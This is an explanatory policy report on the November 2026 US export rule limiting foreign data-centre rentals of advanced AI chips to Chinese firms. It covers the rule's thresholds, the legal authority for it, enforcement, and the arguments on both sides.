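- A Chinese technology group holds 30 per cent of a Singaporean start-up and is not its parent. The start-up needs no special treatment under BIS's wording, but might under Jones Day's if the group has enough influence to control it.
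- A Chinese citizen who lives in Dubai owns all of a company there. The company has no parent in China, so again only the broader reading could cover it.
- A German carmaker has a research centre in Shanghai. The centre is located in China, but the company's headquarters are in Germany.

Suppliers still have to ask about the first two, because a large Chinese stake may be the first sign that the real headquarters are in China.

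In the subletting chains described earlier, BIS's test covers both the owner and the user behind a customer, provided that the data centre can identify them. Computing power provided to a Singapore company counts if the company's parent is in Beijing, even if a German firm does the work. A Beijing laboratory that sublets from a German group gets indirect access, which also counts.

The other difficulty is how to treat a customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Holland & Knight, Jones Day and Katten all read the rule as covering this case, though some summaries do not mention it. The words "to or for" support their reading, at least when the Chinese company has ordered the model, because the data centre is then providing computing power for that company even though it never logs in.

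The 12 million TPP threshold is harder to apply when a firm sells the same model to many buyers. If a developer uses 10,000 H100s to train a model and one of its hundred customers is in Shanghai, counting the whole cluster would make the rule extremely broad, but counting a hundredth of it would leave the developer well below the threshold.

### The five-country requirement

A second requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporting advanced chips to any of these countries, or transferring them within one, now ordinarily requires a licence, regardless of who will use the chips. The 12 million threshold does not apply, so even a single server for a Thai hospital could require a licence.

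BIS says it imposed the requirement because these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand quickly became leading importers of AI chips after the controls on China tightened. The requirement also lets BIS attach terms on remote use to the shipments it approves.

The rule makes an exception for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The exception requires monthly reports, which Katten says the recipients must make and Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must make. It gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones in buying hardware but not in choosing customers, because the other controls still apply. An American provider can bring chips to Johor without a destination licence, for example, but it still needs a licence under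 section 744.24 if it intends to rent more than the threshold to ByteDance.

Companies outside the five countries, such as Datasection, do not need a destination licence for chips in Osaka or Sydney under this part of the rule. But if Datasection's customer is Tencent and Tencent uses more than the threshold, Datasection needs a licence to continue that service.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. Holland & Knight reports a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved companies.

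### Foundries and the Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent enough Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. An earlier BIS rule aims to prevent this by requiring chip factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule reduces the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is based.

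The rule affects some countries friendly to the United States. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers can qualify as "authorized" only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, neither of which includes Israel. An Israeli designer without separate approval from BIS therefore faces immediate disruption.

The rule also removes most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations. BIS kept one of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions, for manufacturing, and restored the earlier requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

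### What 12 million TPP permits

The threshold equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), and faster chips use up the allowance sooner.

| Hardware | TPP each | Number that fits under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell chips | 2,592,000 | 4 racks (288 chips) |

ByteDance's plan for 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would come to 108 times the threshold.

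DeepSeek's V3 gives an idea of what a customer could train without crossing the line. On 760 H100s, the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for it would take

2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours ≈ 153 days

or about five months. If experiments raise the total to between two and four times the final run, as Egan and Heim suggest, the whole project would take 10 to 20 months.

So a Chinese company can rent enough computing power, without a licence for the service, to slowly reproduce one of China's best models of late 2024. It can also adjust existing models and run many small experiments. It could not practically train a current frontier model. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take them more than 50 years. A tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could complete the same run in 90 days.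 Serving a popular chatbot would also be difficult. Corvino estimated that running finished models for users in China required 237,000 H100e, about 300 times the threshold.

The models that can be trained under the threshold will improve as better algorithms get more from the same chips. A customer can also rent from several providers, since the limit applies to a data centre or a linked group, not to the customer's total. Ten separate contracts for 750 H100s each would give it 7,500 chips, which in about 15 days would provide as many chip-hours as V3 required. The chips could not easily train one model together, but they would be very useful for experiments. Each provider and its supplier could check the customer thoroughly and find nothing that required a licence.

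### Three invented customers

Lantern, a robotics start-up in Shenzhen, rents 640 H100s from a Thai provider. The chips total 10.1 million TPP, so the provider needs no licence to serve Lantern. If Lantern asks for another 128 chips, the total rises to 12.1 million, and the provider must get a licence first. If Lantern stays at 640 chips but a second Chinese customer rents 200 H100s, the combined total would be 13.3 million, which exceeds the threshold if the provider has to count its customers together. The provider will also need a licence for Thailand when it next imports chips, even if it plans to rent them only to Thai universities.

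Heron, a games company in Beijing, rents 160 B200s from one operator at each of three sites, in Osaka, Seoul and Sydney. Each site provides 5.76 million TPP, less than half the threshold, but together they exceed it, with 17.3 million. The operator needs a licence if it runs the sites as one system, and could avoid this requirement by separating them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted customers. If Heron connected its machines with its own software after the operator separated the sites, the operator might argue that the data centres themselves remained unlinked, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument if it had noticed heavy traffic among them.

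The third customer, Veldkamp, is a Dutch medical imaging firm that rents 2,000 H100s (31.6 million TPP) in Norway. Nobody needs a licence under section 744.24, because Veldkamp has no connection with a restricted country. On 1 March 2027 a group from Hangzhou buys the whole company. The chips stay in Norway and the same engineers keep training the same models, but the data centre is now serving a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. The operator now needs a licence, on the natural reading of the rule. The 90 days for existing services would not help, because the data centre was not serving a restricted company before publication. The operator's contract should have obliged Veldkamp to announce the sale in advance and allowed the operator to suspend the service. If the group had bought only 30 per cent and Veldkamp had remained independent, no licence would have been necessary.

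### The first weeks

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive. In an unusual remark for a press release, BIS (2026) said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. An agency with doubts about a rule might be slow to grant licenses under it or quick to amend it, so operators have reason to watch who takes charge.

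By late November BIS had posted instructions for the reports that companies must make to use the exception for US-headquartered firms, and warned that the instructions might change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president has also commented on possible restrictions on American firms that operate data centres abroad, but that it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

Law firms have advised operators to check their customer lists to find out which contracts the rule affects, who is responsible for the licences, and how much revenue they could lose. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not entitle a provider to ask about its customers' customers. Such a provider needs the customer's cooperation to satisfy its own supplier. Katten extends the advice to companies that finance data centres, since the rule could bar a provider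 from serving the tenant whose rent secures the lender's loan.

Companies can send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main issues. The comment period does not suspend the rule. It closes 29 days before existing providers must have their licences, so any changes BIS makes in response may come too late for them.

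## Legal authority at home and reach abroad

The November 2026 rule is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the government control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items but does not mention renting them. BIS has firm authority over new shipments of chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Its authority over chips already installed abroad depends on treating a change of tenant as a transfer, which is a possible but strained reading of the statute. Courts have little power to review that reading, and Congress has not passed the bill that would settle the question.

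### The argument from the statute

Suppose a Malaysian data centre has had its chips for a year and now wants to rent 5,000 of them to a company in Beijing. No hardware crosses a border. To require a licence, BIS needs an argument like this:

1. ECRA authorises controls on in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction.
2. An in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use or end user.
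3. Renting the chips to a restricted company changes their end use or end user.
4. BIS may therefore require a licence for the rental.

The statute clearly gives the government power over in-country transfers. Section 4812, in the text on govinfo, covers transfers "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", so the Malaysian company is not exempt just because it is foreign. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an in-country transfer as a "change in the end-use or end user of the item" within one foreign country. Exporting hardware involves shipping or transmitting it, but the definition of a transfer does not mention movement, sale or possession, so a chip could undergo a transfer without being moved.

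The claim that a new tenant changes the end use or the end user is doubtful. ECRA defines neither term. The Export Administration Regulations have long described an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, but a cloud tenant uses the chip without receiving it. BIS seems to rely on end use instead. WilmerHale quotes BIS's position that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" counts as a transfer.

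This works well when the chips start doing something different. If a data centre's computers switch from weather forecasts to missile design, their end use has changed even though their owner and location have not. But if a Chinese retailer replaces a Thai one as the tenant, and both use the chips to train shopping assistants, the chips do the same work as before. To find a new end use here, BIS has to define the use by who benefits from it, which comes close to calling the tenant an end user after all. BIS's May 2025 guidance, which depended on whether a model would serve weapons or military intelligence, fits the statute better than the new rule does.

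Geography is also a problem, because the definition requires the change to happen "within the same foreign country" and the new tenant is in Beijing. BIS can answer that the chips are in Malaysia and do their work there. That answer is reasonable if end use is what matters, but harder to defend if BIS has to rely on a change of end user.

### Why lawyers doubt the authority

WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule. The firm says the rule appears to expand BIS's powers by regulating a service that non-US persons provide, as well as the export of chips.

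The structure of ECRA gives this objection some force. Section 4812 creates a power over items, whoever handles them, and a separate power over activities, which covers only those of US persons in connection with specific concerns such as nuclear explosive devices. A Malaysian company that sells computing power is a foreign person carrying on an activity. If Congress had meant BIS to control foreigners' services in general, it probably would not have limited the power over activities to US persons.

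BIS also said for nearly 18 years that its regulations did not cover providing computing power. The law firm Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing that position considerably without fully overturning it, so ordinary cloud services remain outside the regulations. BIS can point out that its 2009 letter interpreted the law that preceded ECRA. But it did not withdraw the letter after ECRA passed in 2018, and a judge who found the statute unclear would probably give some weight to what the agency had told the industry for so long.

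WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. This is weaker evidence, because an agency can believe it already has a power and still want Congress to confirm it explicitly.

ECRA's statement of policy gives opponents slightly more support. It allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" for certain national security and foreign policy aims, and it warns that unilateral controls are less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same items. But it also lists preserving American military superiority as an aim, and BIS could easily connect advanced AI to that.

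The doubts do not affect all parts of the rule equally.

| Situation | What BIS can regulate | Authority under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships new chips to a foreign data centre that it knows serves Chinese companies | The export or re-export | Firm |
| A foreign data centre rents chips it already has to a new Chinese tenant | An in-country transfer, if a change of tenant is one | Contestable |
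| A foreign data centre continues a rental that began before 19 November 2026 | No obvious transaction | Weak |
| A data centre in the United States rents to a Chinese company | Nothing, under this rule | None claimed |

For existing rentals, WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specifically identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would lift.

If a court ruled that a change of tenant is not a transfer, BIS could achieve much of the same result by attaching terms to new shipments. It did this in January 2026 for sales to China itself, according to the Federal Register. But the terms would not affect chips already delivered without them, so operators with enough of those chips for their Chinese tenants could keep renting them out until they needed more.

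### The claims about past rentals

BIS claims that its 2023 licence requirement already covered Chinese companies renting most of a data centre. This claim raises a different legal issue because it concerns the meaning of a regulation already in force. Holland & Knight quotes the preamble's assertion that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where a Chinese company is the final recipient or end user.

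Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past data-centre deployments "significant but contestable". Wiley in effect disagrees with them, saying that before the rule, US export controls did not bar remote access to chips from places to which exporting them would have required a licence. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly equate delivering computing power as a service with supplying chips "for an entity" in China.

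A company accused over an old rental would have a good defence. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous, and not if a new reading creates unfair surprise. Courts also refuse to uphold penalties when a company had no fair warning that its conduct was illegal. A provider could cite the 2009 letter and BIS's October 2023 statement that it was still considering how to respond to renting.

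That defence would help a supplier less if it had doubts at the time, or if its "tenant" had really financed the purchase. Even a weak claim gives BIS some bargaining power. ECRA allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a supplier that shipped $100 million of servers could face a claim for $200 million. Some companies may prefer to disclose old deals and negotiate.

### How far courts can review the rule

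Companies usually challenge federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court strike down a rule that is unlawful or poorly reasoned. But Section 4821 of ECRA, also on govinfo, exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. BIS could therefore put the rule into effect before taking comments, and a court cannot set it aside merely because BIS ignored an important objection.

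A National Academies Press volume describes a similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which was then unusual among the major export-control statutes.

Companies can still claim that an agency has violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statutory powers, but the second claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not allow the Commerce Department to put it on the Entity List over human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the argument but required the company to show a clear violation of the statute, and refused to suspend the listing. BIS would probably survive the same test here, because "change in the end-use" arguably covers a change of tenant.

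A defendant in a penalty case or a prosecution would have a better chance, since a judge might then have to decide what the statute means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes. The ruling rested on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that ECRA excludes, so lawyers could argue about whether the ruling applies to export controls. Criminal defendants can also ask the court to resolve real ambiguity in their favour.

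It may be years before anyone brings such a case. The companies with the most reason to sue are data-centre operators and server dealers, and they need BIS to grant their next licence. Most will probably comply with the rule even if their lawyers think part of it is invalid.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt by adding remote access to what ECRA lets the government control. BIS would no longer have to show that a rental was a transfer. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators have introduced their own version, S. 3519.

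Both versions concern remote use of a controlled item over a network. The House text focuses on access by foreign persons, while the Senate text covers only users with specified links to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) criticises the Senate definition as too narrow because it might miss, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The November rule avoids this problem by using the ultimate parent as the test.

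A definition based on foreign persons also leaves a gap, because under the U.S. Code a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, whoever owns it. A Chinese group could rent cloud computing through a Delaware subsidiary, and the government would have to show that the parent in China was the one with access.

Any definition that depends on distance can also miss users who travel to the data centre. An engineer who flies from Beijing to Johor and trains a model inside the data centre is not using the chips remotely. She could bring the training data on hard drives and take the finished model home the same way. The November rule again handles this case better, because it depends on which company the computing is for, not where its staff are.

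The bill would only authorize BIS to act, and BIS would then have to write a rule. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that the bill had not become law. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Chips inside the United States

A data centre in Virginia can still rent advanced chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work without an export licence. National Law Review explains that the new control does not apply because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. This holds even if the customer's engineers visit the site, because ECRA's definition of an export covers releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States but not letting the foreigner use a machine.

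The rule could therefore make American data centres more attractive to Chinese tenants. A company that needs 5,000 H100s and cannot get a licensed rental in Malaysia could legally ask a provider in Texas instead. American providers may refuse for political reasons, and Oracle's withdrawal from its reported deal with Tencent suggests that officials can discourage rentals without a rule. But a provider that ignored such pressure would not break this rule.

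The older restrictions on US persons still apply, so an American provider cannot freely rent to a tenant it knows is designing missiles. They do not easily extend to a Chinese retailer.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a more promising basis for a general restriction. Commerce relied on it for the January 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers. Under a declared emergency, the president could use the act to ban American data centres from renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, without waiting for Congress. Providers might argue that the act exempts information and informational materials, although raw processing power has little in common with a book or a film.

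### Privacy law and customer contracts

A government that can restrict rentals does not automatically have the right to see providers' records. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, as cloud providers generally do. With some exceptions, these companies may not disclose the contents of customers' files or volunteer customer records to a government agency.

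An agency can subpoena a customer's name and address, length of service, session times and means of payment. More detailed records generally require a court order, and contents require a stricter process still. BIS could therefore use much of the billing information that providers already hold to investigate a suspected tenant, but an American provider could not send BIS a monthly list of all its Chinese customers without their consent or another legal basis.

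The act is less strict about disclosing customer records, though not contents, to private companies. The November rule uses this kind of private channel by requiring chip suppliers to collect information from data centres and be ready to produce it. BIS can then ask the supplier rather than the cloud provider. This works for facts about ownership and chip numbers, but it would not justify reading a customer's training data.

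A provider's contracts may also conflict with US rules. It may have promised to keep a customer's identity confidential, or to supply computing power for five years with no right to stop if American law changes. Under English law, which many international contracts use, illegality in another country does not normally excuse a company from performing a contract unless performance takes place in that country. A Malaysian provider that disconnects a customer to comply with a US rule could therefore owe damages, unless the contract covers export controls or Malaysian law also forbids the service. New contracts can easily fix this, but a provider cannot change an existing one without the customer's agreement.

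### Data protection and Chinese law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about people, not companies, so it covers the names, birth dates and addresses of a Beijing company's owners but not the fact that the company rents 2,000 chips. A provider in Europe needs a lawful reason to collect these personal details and pass them on, and an obligation under American law does not count as a legal obligation for this purpose. The provider could instead rely on its legitimate interest in buying chips, if it collected no more than it needed.

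The EU's Data Act goes further in one respect by requiring cloud providers to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with EU or member-state law. This could matter if US officials wanted a tenant's technical records, but it should not prevent a provider from telling its supplier whether the tenant has a Chinese parent.

Chinese law is a more direct obstacle. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue in a Chinese court. The Data Security Law, also from 2021, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone helping to implement American restrictions on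 Huawei's AI chips could be violating the sanctions law. The ministry could issue a similar warning about rentals.

These laws could stop a Chinese tenant from answering questions about its ownership. The November rule treats missing information as a red flag, so a tenant that obeys Chinese law might prevent its provider from buying more chips.

A provider's risk depends on what it has in China. Microsoft has staff and customers there, so a Chinese judgment could hurt it. A small Malaysian operator with no Chinese assets has much less to fear from a Chinese court, though it may still worry about losing its only large tenant.

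### Enforcement on foreign soil

ECRA may apply to a Malaysian company, but US agents cannot search its offices without Malaysia's consent. When US agents inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025, they went with Singapore police. BIS's main sanction is therefore to cut off the supply of chips, which it can do from Washington.

BIS may use measures such as Entity List designations and temporary export bans against foreigners involved in evasion. These threats should work well on a company that wants to expand. They could also deter an operator that plans no new purchases, because replacement parts and software updates can be subject to the regulations too. The threat is weakest against a company set up to run one cluster for one tenant, because it could collect rent for several years and then close. Its owners could start another company for the next cluster, although the licence requirement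 for Malaysia would now give BIS a chance to examine the new buyer.

BIS also has some leverage over governments. When it reviews licences for the five countries that now need them, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review. Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate because its data-centre industry depends on American chips and its state of Johor has most of the known overseas capacity for Chinese tenants.

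Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use (The Vanguard USA reports the plan). The two figures are useful together. At Epoch AI's ratio of about 945 H100e per megawatt, a site that has imported 50,000 H100e should need about

50,000 ÷ 945 ≈ 53 megawatts

when fully in use. A site that never draws more than 20 megawatts may have idle chips or missing ones, and inspectors could go and count them. A check like this might have helped investigators with Megaspeed's unaccounted-for hardware. But imports and power use do not identify tenants, so Malaysia would have to ask for customer records as well if it wanted to help enforce the rental rule.

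BIS has few people to do this work abroad. In 2023 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The November rule adds to the workload with licence applications from five countries, applications from existing data centres and monthly reports on shipments to American-owned sites. Those reports must identify the parties and their parents, the type and number of chips, and their total processing performance. They would give BIS a useful inventory, but someone would have to check it. Chinese rentals are concentrated at a few large sites, so a handful of trained inspectors could visit all of them regularly.

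Nvidia can act without any of these legal powers by choosing its customers. It reportedly refuses to supply cloud providers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This limit and the government's threshold catch different providers. A provider that rents all of its 700 H100s to a Chinese start-up would be below the rule's threshold but over Nvidia's limit. A provider with 36,000 B200s could rent 17,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, although those 17,000 chips have about 51 times as much computing power as the rule allows without a licence.

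A provider can also easily get under a percentage limit by adding other customers while keeping its Chinese ones. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so it may have to rely on what they report about the final buyer. Still, a refusal from Nvidia takes effect at once, whereas BIS would first have to learn about the rental and then be willing to act on it. A provider that disagrees with Nvidia's refusal cannot appeal to a court and has few other places to buy comparable chips.

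## The arguments for and against restricting rentals

The main argument for restricting rentals is that a ban on selling chips makes little sense if the banned customers can rent them. Opponents reply that renting has advantages over selling, because a provider can monitor a tenant and cut it off, the rent goes to companies outside China, and the tenant has less reason to develop its own chips. The November 2026 rule restricted only large rentals abroad, so the argument remains unsettled.

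### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction reason roughly as follows:

1. The United States stops Chinese companies from buying advanced chips in order to slow their development of powerful AI.
2. Developing AI takes computing power, and it matters little who possesses the chips.
3. A company that rents chips gets most of the computing power it would have got by buying them.
4. Anyone who supports the sales ban for this reason should therefore want to restrict rentals too.

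Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act in the House, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls, according to Tan. He told Congress that rentals give China "a real tool to sidestep" the rules, Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has given similar warnings. The senators behind the bill are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS called the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch.

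Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made the fullest case for restricting rentals. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and three co-signers from other organisations argued that China's military quickly adapts commercial AI for its own use. They cited a CSET analysis of thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. They also cited a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions over human rights violations, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

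The contracts are good evidence that a rule could not easily separate military customers from commercial ones. They do not show that the suppliers rented advanced chips or needed them for the work. The iFlytek case is more direct evidence, but it concerns one company.

The second and third steps are strong for training large models, which developers can do from another continent. The first step is weaker because the argument only works for people who accept the sales ban. Someone who thinks the ban is a mistake could argue for removing the inconsistency by lifting the ban. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, which would loosen the ban, and in November it restricted large rentals of the same chip.

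The rules are still inconsistent. A Chinese company needs a licensed seller to buy a single H200, but since 19 November 2026 it can rent about 750 of them in Malaysia without a licence for the service, and any number in Virginia for ordinary commercial work. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act could fairly cite the Virginia case as a reason to pass it.

Supporters also expect restricting rentals to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Tan reports that the Trump administration kept its access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending newly expanded export controls. An offer to license chips is worth less if China can rent better ones. Access to rented chips may explain Beijing's lukewarm response to the offer of H200s, but so might a policy of promoting Chinese chips, which Beijing would probably pursue anyway.

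### Who would leave rentals open

Nvidia is the most prominent opponent. It lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The company says export controls have already made it give up the Chinese market to foreign competitors, and The Next Web quotes its warning that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next".

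Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle made similar objections to the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, said the rule's country caps would end up "pushing the world to alternative technologies", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*. Ken Glueck of Oracle said the rule would "cost the US critical technology leadership", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions*. These objections carry less weight against a rental rule aimed mainly at Chinese customers, because the Diffusion Rule limited sales to most of the world.

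Most of the parties to the debate have money at stake.

| Party | Effect of restricting rentals |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Loses sales to providers that serve Chinese tenants |
| Cloud providers outside the United States | Lose tenants, in some cases the main one |
| Host countries such as Malaysia | Lose investment and rent |
| US AI developers | Gain, because Chinese rivals have less computing power |
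| Chinese chip makers | Gain customers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips |

American companies have conflicting interests. Nvidia argues that access to its chips ties foreign developers to American technology. Supporters of restrictions say the same access helps Chinese developers catch up with American developers and take their customers. Both claims could be true, since a Chinese lab that trains on Nvidia chips and writes its software for them is both a loyal Nvidia customer and a competitor to OpenAI.

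### Cutting off a tenant

In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) note that cloud providers already meter usage and can in principle adjust or revoke access in real time. Tan describes the strategic version of the argument, which is that Washington could leave rentals alone for now and cut them off quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening. It could do so only once, because China would then stop relying on them, so cutting them off early would waste the option.

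Cutting off a customer requires knowing who it is. Alibaba rents from Megaspeed through companies in Singapore and the Cayman Islands, so an official who wanted to disconnect it would first have had to discover that arrangement.

Restricting rentals also requires a government willing to act, and the Megaspeed case is discouraging. The government did not add the company to its trade blacklist until 24 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list. In the meantime, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to Global News. If diplomacy can delay action against a provider suspected of smuggling, it can also delay action against an ordinary commercial tenant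 such as ByteDance, which should be a harder target.

Once Washington did act, Malaysia followed quickly. Its trade ministry had an agency tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed and six related companies, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). So a cut-off can work, but Washington may take much longer to decide on one than operators take to disconnect the customer.

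A government that waits for a dangerous model to appear before cutting off a tenant is too late to prevent that model, because the tenant keeps anything it has trained and downloaded. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia could perform the computation reported for DeepSeek's V3 in about 20 days. The November rule gives existing providers 90 days to get a licence, which is long enough for four such runs. A late cutoff would still prevent the tenant's next model and stop it from using those chips to serve its own customers.

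The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese companies were also trying to lock in overseas capacity before a rule arrived. Washington gains less from holding the power to restrict rentals in reserve if tenants can anticipate the restriction and secure capacity first.

The November rule lets BIS approve some rentals and refuse others, so it can keep using licences as a bargaining tool for as long as Chinese companies want to rent, unlike a cut-off that works only once. But each refusal makes renting less dependable, which probably makes licences a weaker bargaining tool over time.

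### Watching a tenant

The US government could learn about Chinese AI from the companies that rent out the chips. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. It can't monitor a Huawei chip or a smuggled Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre this way.

However, Tan also reports that providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly for privacy, although they technically could. Learning what a tenant's work is for would require something closer to surveillance. The surveillance law is also most useful with American providers, but most of the known Chinese rentals are in Southeast Asia, many of them with local companies. Tan suspects that Chinese companies avoid American data centres because they expect the US government to watch them. If so, the tenants of most interest are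 also the hardest to observe.

Nvidia now requires its partners to join a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence to keep their official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The system could help Nvidia track its chips, but it would not necessarily identify a tenant's parent company or what the tenant uses the chips for.

Closer monitoring also undermines the argument that open rentals keep Chinese customers from switching to Huawei. Tang and Tran point out that stricter customer checks raise counterintelligence concerns in the customer's country and make it want its own computing power more. A provider that watched Chinese tenants closely enough to satisfy American intelligence agencies would give them a good reason to switch. People who defend rentals both as a way to monitor Chinese customers and as a way to keep them have to explain how a provider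 could watch them closely without driving them away.

Nobody outside government can say how valuable the intelligence has been. Tan treats its value as an open question that Congress should examine before restricting access. That is sensible, since intelligence officials could tell Congress in private what they have learned from rentals and whether they could have learned it another way.

### Revenue and the host countries

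Rentals bring in a lot of money, but nobody has published how much of it comes from Chinese customers. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after the chip controls began, according to a JPMorgan report described in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Asia Times (2026) puts Singapore's share at about a fifth of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue for the year to January 2026, or roughly $43 billion. A billing address does not show where the chips went or who used them, so these figures are at best an upper bound on what Nvidia earned through Singapore from Chinese demand.

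Restricting rentals would cost companies less than the revenue they earn from Chinese tenants. If Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes, it can sell the chips that would have gone to Johor to someone else. A small provider with a long lease on one building has fewer alternatives. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports one reaction to Nvidia's demand that providers do most of their business outside China: "It will definitely hurt business".

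Malaysia has more to lose than most countries. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times. After the rule came out, a banking executive in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had paused new deals, and a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

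Malaysia's exposure to rental restrictions depends on disputed facts. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 per cent of Johor's computing capacity. A source familiar with DayOne, one of the main operators there, said that less than 40 per cent of DayOne's bookings were for TikTok, which used ordinary processors rather than AI chips at its sites. If so, restrictions would do DayOne much less damage, but the claim is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's inference that ByteDance runs AI work there. DayOne also had a reason to reassure investors, having recently put its plans to go public on hold.

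Host governments have an interest in open rentals but have not defended them very hard. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the rule and told operators that they "should not operate in Malaysia" if they were not prepared to comply with US rules. Singapore says it is seeking "trusted access" to advanced chips, according to Financial Express' *How US is tightening AI chip rules after the Nvidia spy scandal*. Both governments seem to value a steady supply of American chips more than Chinese tenants.

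China objected much more strongly. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect Chinese interests. In 2025, when the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, Beijing imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, though Tan notes that American tariffs also contributed. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Retaliation could therefore harm the United States far more than the lost rental income would, and the risk of it is probably the most serious economic objection.

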